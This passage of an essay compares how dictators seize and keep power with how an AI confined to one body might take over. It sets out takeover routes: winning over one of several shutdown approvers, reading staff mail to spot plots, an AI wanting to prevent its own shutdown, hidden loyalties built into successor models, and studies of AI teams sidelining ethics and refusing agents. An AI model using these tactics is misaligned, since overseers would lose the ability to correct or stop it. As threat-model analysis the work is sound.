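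These rates don't show what would happen if a randomly chosen general tried to seize power. Capozza (2026) points out in *When Coups Win* that plotters choose their moment and move only when their chances justify the risk of execution, so dictators whose allies never find a good moment aren't counted. The success rate is therefore better evidence of how much risk plotters accept than of how secure rulers are.

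Critics think that Singh goes too far in dismissing politics and the public. Orbach notes that German officers who had begun to join the plot of July 1944 deserted it once they heard that Hitler was alive, and that a Japanese army revolt in 1936 collapsed after the emperor ordered his generals to crush it. These cases may fit Singh's theory better than Orbach allows. If every officer expects the others to obey the emperor, they can all predict which side will win once he gives an order, which is very close to Hume's account of fear. *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq 2026), a study of more than 320 coups, includes civilians in the "coup coalition" that overthrows presidents.

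In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz doubts that controlling the news matters as much as Singh claims. In 2016 Turkish rebels seized the state broadcaster and still lost. President Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. An AI trying to convince officers that it had already won would face the same difficulty, because no single channel now reaches everyone. However, it could write different messages for many channels at once.

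### When the public refuses

The crowds in Turkey did roughly what La Boétie recommended, though to protect a ruler. In December 1989, the Romanian government summoned a crowd of about 100,000 to support the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, but the crowd demanded that he resign. Protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against them, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik counts this as a popular uprising, but it succeeded because soldiers refused orders. The public and the ruling coalition are not entirely separate checks on a ruler, since a crowd can show soldiers that many others have stopped obeying.

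Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the best-known attempt to measure how well mass refusal works. In their 2011 book on civil resistance they compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They argue that peaceful campaigns succeed more often because they attract many more people, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. The comparison is observational, and people may choose peaceful methods where the army is already wavering.

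Campaigns have since succeeded less often. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Governments had become better at dividing and outlasting movements, and movements had come to rely more on street demonstrations and online organizing than on strikes and long preparation. If human governments can learn to resist mass refusal within a decade or two, an AI that had read about every past campaign might learn faster.

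### How a ruler escapes the check

Svolik divides dictators into contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten to remove them, and established autocrats, who have taken so much power from their allies that the threat is no longer credible. Svolik argues that contested autocrats should rarely become established, but that it can happen because allies are never certain a rebellion will succeed. This uncertainty makes them tolerate small power grabs, each of which makes the next rebellion harder.

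A simple calculation, much cruder than Svolik's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a ruler takes power from an ally one unit at a time. The ally would recover everything he has lost if he rebelled successfully, but he would lose 19 units if the rebellion failed. The rebellion has a 90% chance of success after the first theft, and the chance falls by four percentage points with each theft after that.

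After the first theft, the ally would risk an expected loss of 1.9 for an expected gain of 0.9, so he doesn't rebel. After the tenth he has ten units to recover, but his chance of success is only 54%, and he would risk 8.7 to gain 5.4. The expected loss also exceeds the expected gain after every theft in between. If the ruler had tried to take all ten units at the start, the ally would have rebelled, because his expected gain would have been 9 and his expected loss 1.9.

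Committees that meet regularly under fixed rules make such thefts easier to notice. Svolik credits them with keeping the Chinese leaders Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao in check, but they did not restrain Mao Zedong, whose following was so large that nobody could credibly threaten him.

McGovern explains why a ruler might go further and attack his allies openly. A purge angers them and at first raises the risk of a coup. If the ruler survives, he has broken the networks of trust that plotters need. The people he promotes have little power of their own and owe him their positions. He may have fewer powerful friends, but his potential enemies have lost more than he has.

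### Stalin's rise

When Lenin, the leader of the Soviet Communist Party, had his first stroke in May 1922, Stalin was not his obvious successor. Leon Trotsky had built the Red Army. Grigory Zinoviev headed the party in Petrograd and led the Communist International, and Lev Kamenev headed the party in Moscow. Stalin had become general secretary only the month before.

Under the party's rules, the general secretary could turn his influence over appointments into votes. Stalin's office assigned many of the secretaries who ran local party organizations, and those secretaries had a large say in who became delegates to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, which chose the party's top leaders and could dismiss the general secretary. By filling local posts, Stalin came to choose the people who could remove him. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of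 power. It took years, and each appointment looked routine on its own.

In a letter he dictated in the winter of 1922–23, Lenin warned his comrades that Stalin had concentrated enormous power and was too rude for his post, and he asked them to find a way to remove him. Lenin died in January 1924, and the party's leaders considered the letter that May. Zinoviev and Kamenev spoke in favor of keeping Stalin because they were more afraid of Trotsky, and Trotsky said nothing. The ruling coalition could probably have removed Stalin then without losing much.

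The other party leaders helped Stalin defeat one another. Zinoviev and Kamenev worked with him against Trotsky, who lost control of the army in January 1925. They then turned against Stalin, but he had already allied with Nikolai Bukharin, who wanted to let peasants trade freely. Zinoviev and Kamenev lost the vote at the December 1925 congress by 559 to 65. They joined forces with Trotsky the next year, and by the end of 1927 the party had expelled all three. In 1928 Stalin began seizing grain from the peasants. Bukharin opposed this, and he lost his seat in the party's top body in November 1929.

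Stalin took about seven years to defeat his rivals, and he used hardly any violence against other party leaders. At each stage he needed a majority against only one group, and he could count on people who expected to benefit from its defeat. His rivals had reason to dislike each other, but they kept using their influence against one another instead of against him.

The terror came later, when few could have resisted it. Courts sentenced Zinoviev and Kamenev to death in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. Stalin also turned on people who had supported him. Khrushchev revealed in 1956 that the police had arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 congress, and that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members it elected to the Central Committee had been shot. Stalin kept power until he died of a stroke in 1953.

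Stalin's terror is a good example of the purges McGovern describes. It also fits Capozza's model, in which terror protects a ruler from coups but damages the state he wants to control. Stalin's purge of the officer corps left the Red Army badly short of experienced commanders when Germany invaded in 1941. The Soviet case fits less well with the model's implication that indiscriminate terror topples regimes, because Stalin's terror struck loyal and disloyal people alike and his regime survived.

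### Whether an AI could do as Stalin did

In an online discussion in 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't become a dictator the way Stalin did, without superhuman intelligence or charisma. People often say that they will shut down an AI if they catch it seeking power in bad ways. Byrnes replied that the Soviets could have said they would jail Stalin if they caught him doing the same, but they didn't jail him.

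His opponent had claimed that an AI takeover would be slow and difficult, not impossible, while the AI still relied on human industry. He answered that Stalin had been willing to wait a long time, already had considerable power as general secretary, and had built up loyalists while making and breaking alliances. Violence came afterwards, and he expected a successful AI takeover to look much the same. He also pointed out that Stalin had inherited a working state, and that others, such as Trotsky, had organized the supplies that won the civil war.

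The answer mostly concedes Byrnes's point, since it explains how Stalin succeeded but gives no reason why people would stop an AI that used the same method. Lenin's letter strengthens the comparison, because Stalin's colleagues did, in a sense, catch him, but decided he was still useful. A company or government might similarly keep a worrying AI if each faction found it helpful against a rival.

The disagreement over industry matters more for an AI with one body. Byrnes imagined an AI on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots, to show that an AI could survive without people. It would run another copy of itself on every chip it scavenged. An AI limited to one body couldn't do that. It would have to keep other minds working for it, and those minds would be human if no other machines could do the work. Like Stalin, it would need to take over a working society instead of replacing it.

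### What human subordinates could do about a one-body AI

If an AI that cannot be copied relied on human staff rather than other AI systems, it would face the check that removed about 45% of dictators. It would also depend on people a dictator can usually ignore, such as the technicians who supply its electricity and repair its hardware. If any one of them could switch it off, they wouldn't need to coordinate. With five such technicians, each with an independent 20% chance of deciding to switch it off, the chance that at least one would do so is about 67%. If all five had to agree, the chance would be about 0.03%.

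Companies often require several people to approve an important action, to protect against a single careless or malicious employee. The same rule for shutting down an AI would recreate the problem coup plotters face. If five people all had to approve the shutdown, the AI would need to keep only one of them on its side.

An AI would also lack what Hume calls the opinion of right, because nobody has grown up believing that a particular machine is entitled to rule. Hume thinks that even a wise and virtuous leader has little influence beyond a narrow circle without a public position. Stalin's office gave him such a position. An AI could get one by taking an official role or by working through a human official, though that person might break away, as Cortés did from the governor of Cuba.

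The AI's main advantage over a human ruler would probably be information. Ghana's generals could not meet without making Acheampong suspicious, even though he could watch them only by ordinary means. An AI that handled an organization's mail and calendars could notice such a meeting as soon as somebody arranged it. It could also ask each subordinate privately what he thought, while the subordinates knew little about one another. By Singh's account, subordinates in that position would tend to stay with the AI even if most wanted to be rid of it.

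Subordinates can easily reduce this advantage by talking in person, away from any device the AI can read, but they would still need a reason to act. Stalin's allies put up with a great deal as long as the victims were other people. An AI that paid its staff well and left their positions alone might give them no more reason to rebel than Stalin gave his supporters in the 1920s.

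## Checking what a leader's death or removal ends

Stalin's colleagues never removed him, and he ruled until he died of a stroke. An AI confined to one body could be lost just as suddenly, and without a backup nobody could restore it. If it had no followers yet, destroying it would end the danger. If it already ran an organization, the members would still have their posts and weapons, and the remaining danger would depend largely on how they used them.

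### How easily one body can be killed

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal by nature because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by joining others who are in the same danger. A ruler therefore has to fear both a lone poisoner and an alliance of enemies, and a machine in one building is exposed to attack in much the same way.

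Few rulers are assassinated. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Of these, 251 got as far as a shot or an explosion, and 59 killed the leader. A leader's chance of being assassinated in a given year was nearly 1% in the 1910s and below 0.3% by the end of the period. At 0.3% a year, a leader has about a 94% chance of avoiding assassination for 20 years. Those odds reflect bodyguards and the fear of punishment, but an AI in a locked building could have guards too.

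Hobbes also thought that vulnerability makes people dangerous. He argued that because anybody might attack, the most reasonable way to be safe is to master others first, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. An AI that wanted to survive and had no backup would have a stronger motive to do this than a digital model that expected its operators to restore it. The one-body limit would make an AI easier to stop, but it might also give the AI a reason to prevent people from stopping it. How much this matters depends on whether the AI cares about its own survival, which its builders may be able to influence.

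### Dictators who die of natural causes

Even if a ruler dies, the regime may not fall. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. By a regime they mean the group in power and its rules for governing. The table gives the figures from the summary they wrote for a general audience, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

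| What happened afterwards | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup during the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

The difference between the columns makes a death look more harmless than it is, because the two groups of regimes already differed. A dictator can die in office only if nobody has overthrown him first. The 79 who did had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for dictators who left in other ways. Their supporters had chosen to keep them and had good reason to agree quickly on a successor who would protect their privileges. The other exits include coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, according to a press release from Frantz's university, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In many of those cases somebody was trying to destroy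 the regime, which helps explain why it often fell.

About 13% of the 79 regimes fell within a year of the leader's death. If 76% were still in power after five years, then the survivors fell at a rate of only about 3% a year over the next four. A regime therefore seems to be around four times as likely to fall in the first year after a leader's natural death as in the years that follow, although most regimes survive that first year.

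A dictatorship is more likely to collapse after its leader dies if that leader held most of the power. This happened to 22% of highly personalized dictatorships, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other institutions. This is somewhat reassuring if an AI would keep all power to itself, but 78% of the personalized regimes survived.

### Assassinations that hit and assassinations that missed

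Assassination attempts are more common in wartime and against autocrats, so a country that changes after an assassination might have been about to change anyway. Jones and Olken therefore compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts that failed after the weapon had gone off. In 1939 bad weather stopped Hitler from flying, so he left a Munich beer hall to catch a train 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. In 1976 a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders. If luck decides which leaders survive, later differences between the two groups of countries are effects of the leader's death.

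The two groups did look alike beforehand in how many were democracies, how many were at war and how long their leaders had ruled. They differed noticeably only in population. Jones and Olken then found that:

- An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if the assassin killed the leader than if he survived.
- Ten years later, countries that had been autocracies were 19 points more likely to be democracies if the assassination had succeeded. After 20 years the difference was much smaller.
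- Over the next 20 years, the share of leaders who changed by lawful means was 19 points higher.
- Killing the leader of a democracy had no detectable effect on its institutions.

These results are consistent with the 87% figure. A rise of 13 points is large, but autocracies seldom become democracies within a year or two, so most countries whose autocrat was killed must have remained autocracies. Jones and Olken found much smaller effects for natural and accidental deaths, and these were limited to extreme autocrats. One likely reason is that a ruler's allies have time to choose a successor when he is ailing but not when he is assassinated.

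Sabotaging an AI would be more like an assassination than a natural death, so the larger effect is probably the relevant one. But about three quarters of serious assassination attempts failed. Jones and Olken estimate that failures slightly reduced the chance of democracy, perhaps because surviving autocrats tightened their control. They consider this estimate more speculative because it compares years with attempts to years without them. Across successes and failures, an attempt on an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by only about three percentage points.

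There is also some evidence that killing a leader can make violence worse. In countries already fighting a small war, the war was 33 percentage points more likely to intensify if the leader died, though this rests on few cases. In large wars, the leader's death may instead have brought the end closer.

### Venezuela after Maduro

In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the United States imprisoned him. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. That month, Guevara (2026) wrote in *How Maduro's Dictatorship Plans to Survive* that the system had been badly disrupted but had not collapsed. Power had passed to Rodríguez, her brother Jorge (the head of the National Assembly) and a small circle of senior officials.

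Guevara is an opposition politician whom the regime once jailed, so he had reason to distrust the new leaders. He expected them to stall by making concessions they could reverse, such as freeing prisoners whom they could rearrest, in exchange for gains that would be hard to take back, such as access to frozen funds. He thought they most wanted foreign investment without political freedom, as in China or Saudi Arabia, and would give up their old ideology to get it.

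His prediction that they would play for time has held up fairly well so far. On 29 October, according to MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026), Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date. She argued that only somebody who knew the state deeply could lead the transition. In mid-November she was still acting president. Mann's *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* (2026) reports that she told The New Yorker she had never wished to take part in elections and, when asked whether she would run, answered "I don't know".

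The people around Maduro kept their posts, but much of what he stood for did not last the year. María Corina Machado, the leader of the opposition, returned to Venezuela in October after ten months abroad and seven failed attempts to get back. President Trump has said that the United States is bringing out a lot of Venezuelan oil, which Maduro's government would probably have opposed.

### Iran after Khamenei

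On 28 February 2026, an American and Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, and began a war. The regime soon replaced him with his son Mojtaba, who had been injured in the strike, had never held a government post and was barely known to the public. By June, Mojtaba had issued about a dozen written messages that repeated his father's confrontational ideology, according to *Mojtaba Khamenei*, an AFP report on Space War.

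A fragile ceasefire stopped the war after nearly six weeks. In June the two countries agreed on a draft memorandum as a basis for talks, but a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, soon put the talks in doubt. In August, Mojtaba Khamenei chose Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to run the Supreme National Security Council. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) sees the appointment as part of Mojtaba's consolidation of power. On 30 November Rezaei said the strait would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade.

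The office and its policies outlasted Ali Khamenei, but the balance of power around the office may have shifted. DW's *Iran after Khamenei* (2026) quotes Mojtaba Najafi, a researcher based in France, who says that the war made the Revolutionary Guards more confident. Another analyst, Reza Talebi, describes a slower shift, in which Ali Khamenei spent decades moving power from senior clerics to the security institutions and his own office. Talebi thinks this made the system depend less on one man's religious authority than it had under Khamenei's predecessor, Ruhollah Khomeini. The article leaves open whether Mojtaba Khamenei will direct those institutions or become their instrument.

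He is also an unusually useful example for judging an AI because he governs through written messages and deputies, as an AI on one device might. Nobody has seen him in public since he took office, and he avoids audio and video broadcasts. His case suggests that a ruler whom the public never sees or hears can keep power for at least nine months if he inherits a recognized office and people who want him in it.

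### How an office outlives its holder

Hobbes knew that killing the ruler was not enough to end a state, and he wanted states to survive their rulers. In a later chapter of his book, *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, he writes that kings and whole assemblies die, and that people would fall back into war each time without a right of succession, which he calls an "artificial eternity of life". He thinks a monarch should choose his successor, in words or by following custom, because otherwise the state dissolves when he dies and power goes to whoever can seize it.

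Hobbes also distinguishes a ruler's natural person from his politic person, the one that acts for the public. English lawyers had already used a similar distinction in a doctrine known as the king's two bodies. The king's natural body could be young, sick or dead, but his political body had none of these weaknesses and passed to his heir as soon as he died. In 1561, judges ruled that a lease of land Edward VI had made as a child was valid, because the king in his political body was never a child.

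A corporation also continues to exist after its directors die, because it is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The East India Company existed from 1600 to 1874. An Indian soldier who enlisted in its army served the Company, so the death of a chairman in London did not change his pay or his orders. If an AI built up a company through human directors, the company would still have its money and staff after somebody destroyed the AI, and whoever next gained control of the company could use them.

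Ending an organization therefore takes work beyond removing its leader. Hitler's death did not end his regime. His will named Admiral Karl Dönitz president of Germany, and Dönitz led a government for about three weeks after Hitler's suicide, until Allied troops arrested its members. The Allies then dissolved the Nazi party by law. It is hard to know how long the regime would have lasted without an occupying army.

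### Why Guinea's regime died with its leader

Not every organization can outlast its leader. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares two African countries whose regimes had almost the same formal institutions. After independence, Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré and Tanzania under Julius Nyerere each had one ruling party, a legislature that met regularly and elections held on schedule.

Sékou Touré died in 1984. Before his allies could settle on a successor, the army seized power under Colonel Lansana Conté. It disbanded the party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution. Nyerere retired after Tanzania's 1985 election and handed power to his chosen successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi. Nyerere's party has governed ever since.

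Meng attributes the difference to rules that gave power to people other than the president. Tanzania's constitution limits presidents to two terms and makes the vice-president the successor if the president dies. Nyerere's party leaders held important posts for long periods, so people could see who might succeed him. Guinea's constitution had no clear procedure for succession. Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defense minister empty more than half the time, and his defense ministers served less than three years on average.

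The comparison isn't quite fair, because Nyerere chose when to leave and was alive to support his successor. But Tanzania has since managed a harder succession. When President John Magufuli died in March 2021, his vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, took over as the constitution required. Written rules may matter less than agreement among the elite, though. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave his powers to the chairman of the senate, but the elite passed them to the prime minister, and the regime carried on smoothly.

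These cases show a dilemma for rulers. An organization is more likely to survive its leader if a strong deputy is ready to take over, but that deputy is also the person best placed to overthrow the leader. Meng compares appointing one to handing somebody a sword and pointing it at yourself. Most dictators avoid naming a successor for this reason. An AI confined to one body would face the same choice. Keeping its subordinates weak, as Stalin did, would make its organization more likely to collapse once somebody destroyed the AI, while preparing a successor to continue its work would make the AI easier to remove.

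### Whether the founder's aims survive

An organization can outlive its leader and stop doing what the leader wanted. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for 38 years after Stalin died, but his successors ended the mass terror, and Khrushchev denounced him to a party congress within three years. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, tried to prevent such a change by naming Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and having him swear to uphold the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution, which Juan Carlos, by then king, supported.

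Spain was lucky to become a democracy after Franco's death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, looked at dictators since the end of the Cold War who had ruled for at least 20 years. A year after such a dictator left, the same regime was in power in 45% of cases, a new dictatorship in 31% and a democracy in 24%. When the dictator had ruled for less than 20 years, 48% of exits led to democracy. They suggest that long-lasting rulers stay in power partly by weakening the institutions a democracy would need.

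Repression tended to ease in the five years after a dictator left, especially one who had ruled for 20 years or more. Part of this may be a return to normal, because repression usually rises toward the end of a long rule. The typical result is therefore another dictatorship that treats its people somewhat better, but in which someone still holds dangerous power.

Removing the leader may achieve more when a small group depends on one person. The police arrested Shoko Asahara two months after Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, and Japan executed him in 2018. His followers' successor groups still recruit, but they have carried out no comparable attack. His removal doesn't fully explain this, since the police also seized the movement's laboratories and arrested many of the people who had worked there.

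A simple formula shows why aims tend to fade faster than organizations. Suppose that each new leader keeps a share $b$ of the previous leader's aims, and that a leader lasts $\tau$ years on average. After $T$ years, the share of the founder's aims that remains is

$$b^{\,T/\tau}.$$

Loss of control across generations can be calculated in the same way as loss across layers. If each successor keeps 80% of the aims they inherit and leaders last 20 years, about 11% of the founder's aims remain after 200 years. The formula is crude, because aims can return as well as fade, and written doctrine can slow the loss. Churches have kept the same scriptures for many centuries, though they have often disagreed about what the words require.

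### Lock-in, and how long a machine might last

If nothing interrupts this decay, no ruler's values can last forever. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) examines whether advanced AI could fix some feature of society in place for a very long time, which it calls lock-in. It argues that no ruler has managed this partly because dictators grow old and die, and their successors want different things. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a digital system can preserve a detailed description of somebody's values without error and other AI systems can keep acting on it. According to the report, an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years. In terms of the formula, digital copying would bring $b$ very close to 1.

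A one-body limit would therefore help most with the longest-lasting danger. If nobody can copy an AI's mind, the AI can pass on its aims only by teaching a successor, which is imperfect. An AI could be a better teacher than a dying dictator, though, since it could train its successor for years and test the results. If the limit applied only to that one AI, the AI could also leave its instructions to ordinary digital models, which would preserve them exactly.

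The limit also has less effect if the device lasts much longer than a person. With $\tau = 100$ instead of 20, and each successor still keeping 80%, about 64% of the founder's aims remain after 200 years instead of 11%. Companies usually replace their computers after a few years, but mostly because newer ones are better. The computers on NASA's two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, were still working more than 45 years later, though nobody could repair them in space.

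An AI on Earth could have its parts replaced, but on mortal hardware a new part would not contain what the old one had learned. If engineers replaced a small piece at a time, the rest of the network might train each new piece to do its job, much as people recover some abilities after a minor stroke. Nobody knows whether this would work on a large scale. If it did, the AI might have no natural lifespan.

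The owners of an AI that cannot be copied could make a rule to retire each device after a fixed number of years. Such rules can hold even in a dictatorship. For about 70 years, Mexico's ruling party required every president to leave after a single six-year term, although each chose his own successor. The rule presumably lasted because ambitious people in the party were always waiting for their turn. A retirement date for an AI would be easier to enforce if somebody powerful stood to gain from replacing it.

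## Sorting the routes to power by what they need copied

Rulers have gained power, kept it and left working organizations behind without copying any minds. But several writers on AI regard copying as the main danger, because it could give a power-seeker a workforce of almost any size, with the same skills and loyalties in every post. Their case is strong, though much of it concerns copied workers, and an AI confined to one body might still be able to use those.

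### Companies staffed by copies

Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) starts by explaining why companies stop growing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Large companies can often produce more cheaply than small ones, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, so at some size the added coordination costs cancel the savings.

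Dai, a computer scientist, asks what would happen if every worker in a company were an AI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted. The company would hardly need to monitor its staff, and nobody would hide information to protect a career. It would avoid nearly all the coordination costs that come from people wanting different things, so it could grow far larger than companies do now. If output is all that counts, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AI should not run an entire economy. Some governments might foresee this, nationalize their industries and put them under an AI loyal to a supreme leader. Other countries would then struggle to compete.

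This argument covers only the losses that come from differences in values. Workers who share the chief executive's aims can still misunderstand an order or garble a report, and Canbäck thought better supervision could not remove that loss. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) also addresses it, though Patel, a podcast host, was only 25% sure of the picture.

Patel's example is Google. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and learns about most of their work from filtered reports. Google could run as many copies of an "AI Sundar" as its chips allowed. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every code change. A central "mega-Sundar" would then absorb what the copies had learned by reading their summaries, sharing their internal representations or changing its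 own weights. Patel expects this to end miscommunication almost completely.

Copying would also let a good company duplicate itself. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations are made of people, and nobody can copy people. A company of AI systems could duplicate its best team a thousand times and give each copy a different project.

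Patel expects some limits to remain. A company that plans everything internally can lose touch with what customers want, so it still needs profits and losses to correct it. Copying would solve the principal–agent problem inside the company, but the shareholders would have a worse one than they have now, because the managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know as little as before. The shareholders would resemble the principals Carlier and Davidson worried about, who don't know everything their agent could do.

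Dai describes a company that copies the workers serving a chief executive, who can be human, while Patel describes one that copies the chief executive into 30,000 posts. If a power-seeking AI were the chief executive, a one-body limit would rule out Patel's company but not Dai's, as long as the AI could get ordinary digital models to work for it.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, made a simpler argument based on numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same hardware to run several hundred million instances for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's staff, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The instances would not have to be cleverer than a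 skilled person, and they could earn money to rent more hardware. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Karnofsky considered a world with tens or hundreds of billions of them.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a similar estimate in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). One AI project could run one billion to ten billion instances by 2030 if an AI needs no more computation than a human brain. Forethought counts each instance as about five human workers because it can work around the clock.

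People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky thinks the AI systems could guard against this by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them, which would officially belong to the humans. An AI confined to one body could protect its one building the same way. But it could not do the work of several hundred million people, so limiting every AI to one body would remove most of the force of Karnofsky's argument.

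### The hierarchy without control loss

The formula for a hierarchy's effective force, $F = (a \cdot s)^L$, can show how much perfectly loyal copies would add. If nothing is lost between layers, $a = 1$ and every worker counts in full. The table keeps the span of control at eight and compares hierarchies of six and nine layers. The nine-layer hierarchy is closer to the size Karnofsky has in mind.

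| Share of the leader's intention that each layer passes on | Effective force with 262,144 workers (six layers) | Effective force with 134 million workers (nine layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 69,000 | about 18 million |
| 0.9 | about 139,000 | about 52 million |
| 0.95 | about 193,000 | about 85 million |
| 1 | 262,144 | 134 million |

Replacing six layers of human subordinates with perfect ones would slightly less than double a ruler's effective force if each human layer passed on 90% of his intention, and nearly quadruple it if each passed on 80%. With nine layers, the replacement would multiply his force by about two and a half at 90% and seven and a half at 80%.

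The effect on Williamson's firm is much larger, because control loss stopped it from growing. In the earlier example, the firm lost money once it reached 32,768 workers. Without control loss, its profit at that size is about 25,200 times the bottom wage, and each further layer multiplies the profit by about eight. Even if control loss only falls from 10% to 5% at each layer, the most profitable firm has nine layers and 134 million workers.

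Dai's conclusion therefore holds in this model even if copies are only somewhat more faithful than people. The model is exaggerated, since no company could sell the output of 134 million workers without lowering its prices. It also leaves out speed. The East India Company took about four decades to build an army of 150,000 men, while the owner of enough chips could start that many trained instances in an afternoon.

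### Coups without human accomplices

Forethought applies the same idea to political power. Advanced AI could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers while obeying one person, which would end rulers' dependence on those people.

Forethought describes three ways for a small group to get such help. A leader could openly demand AI systems that put his orders first, as a head of state might do for a new robot army. Someone could build secretly loyal AI systems that pass their tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Any of these could give the group control of a military force, whether through a badly designed chain of command, planted loyalties, hacking or building the force in secret.

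If this worked, it would remove most of the checks that have ended human dictatorships. A ruler served by loyal machines would have no insiders to fear. Strikes and mass refusal would matter much less because he could replace the strikers. Forethought expects that he could eventually replace even his closest allies.

All of this requires copying the workers but not the ruler. In most of the report's scenarios, one human ends up in charge, such as a president, the head of a government AI project or a company's chief executive. An AI confined to one body could hold the same position if it could get such a workforce.

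That condition is hard to meet. A president can order officials to buy machines that obey him, and an executive can have engineers train them. An AI would need similar authority, a human ally who had it, or the skill to alter other models unnoticed. Altering models unnoticed may become easier. Forethought expects AI systems to take over much of the work of developing new AI, with few people checking it, and a system with a hidden loyalty could then build the same loyalty into its successors. An AI that did this work would be about as well placed as the executive to create models that obey it. Forethought also considers a scenario in which a leader stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later take power for themselves.

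Copies could also make a coup harder when the plotter needs only a few commanders, because instances of one model tend to make the same choice. Suppose he needs three of ten, and each has an even chance of joining. If they are people who decide independently, the chance that at least three join is about 95%. If they are ten instances of a model that either supports the coup or doesn't, the chance is 50%. If he needs eight of the ten, the chance is about 5% with independent people and still 50% with copies. Real officers watch one another, so they are not independent, but they can still split in a way that identical copies might not.

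A model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse everywhere it was deployed, whereas human soldiers have seldom all refused together. Forethought therefore recommends training military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders. It also recommends that governments buy from several suppliers, since a hidden loyalty or security hole in one supplier's model would be present in every machine that used it.

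### Whether copies are loyal and well coordinated

The arguments so far assume that copies work together smoothly for whoever directs them. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that copies often neglect part of what they were told, though some of these lapses would not hinder a would-be ruler.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting proposals and two were software projects. Each team consisted of instances of one model in different roles, and the single agent was the same model working alone. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. On the consulting tasks, graders scored the single agent's proposals 2.92 points higher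 on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers excluded the cases in which the model had refused the job.

When some agents on a team refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on without them. La Boétie's remedy for tyranny was for subordinates to stop serving, but here a few refusals achieved little.

Some of the same researchers looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They used a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the project into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost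 below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models and measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. The model's behavior alone was not enough to predict the team's behavior.

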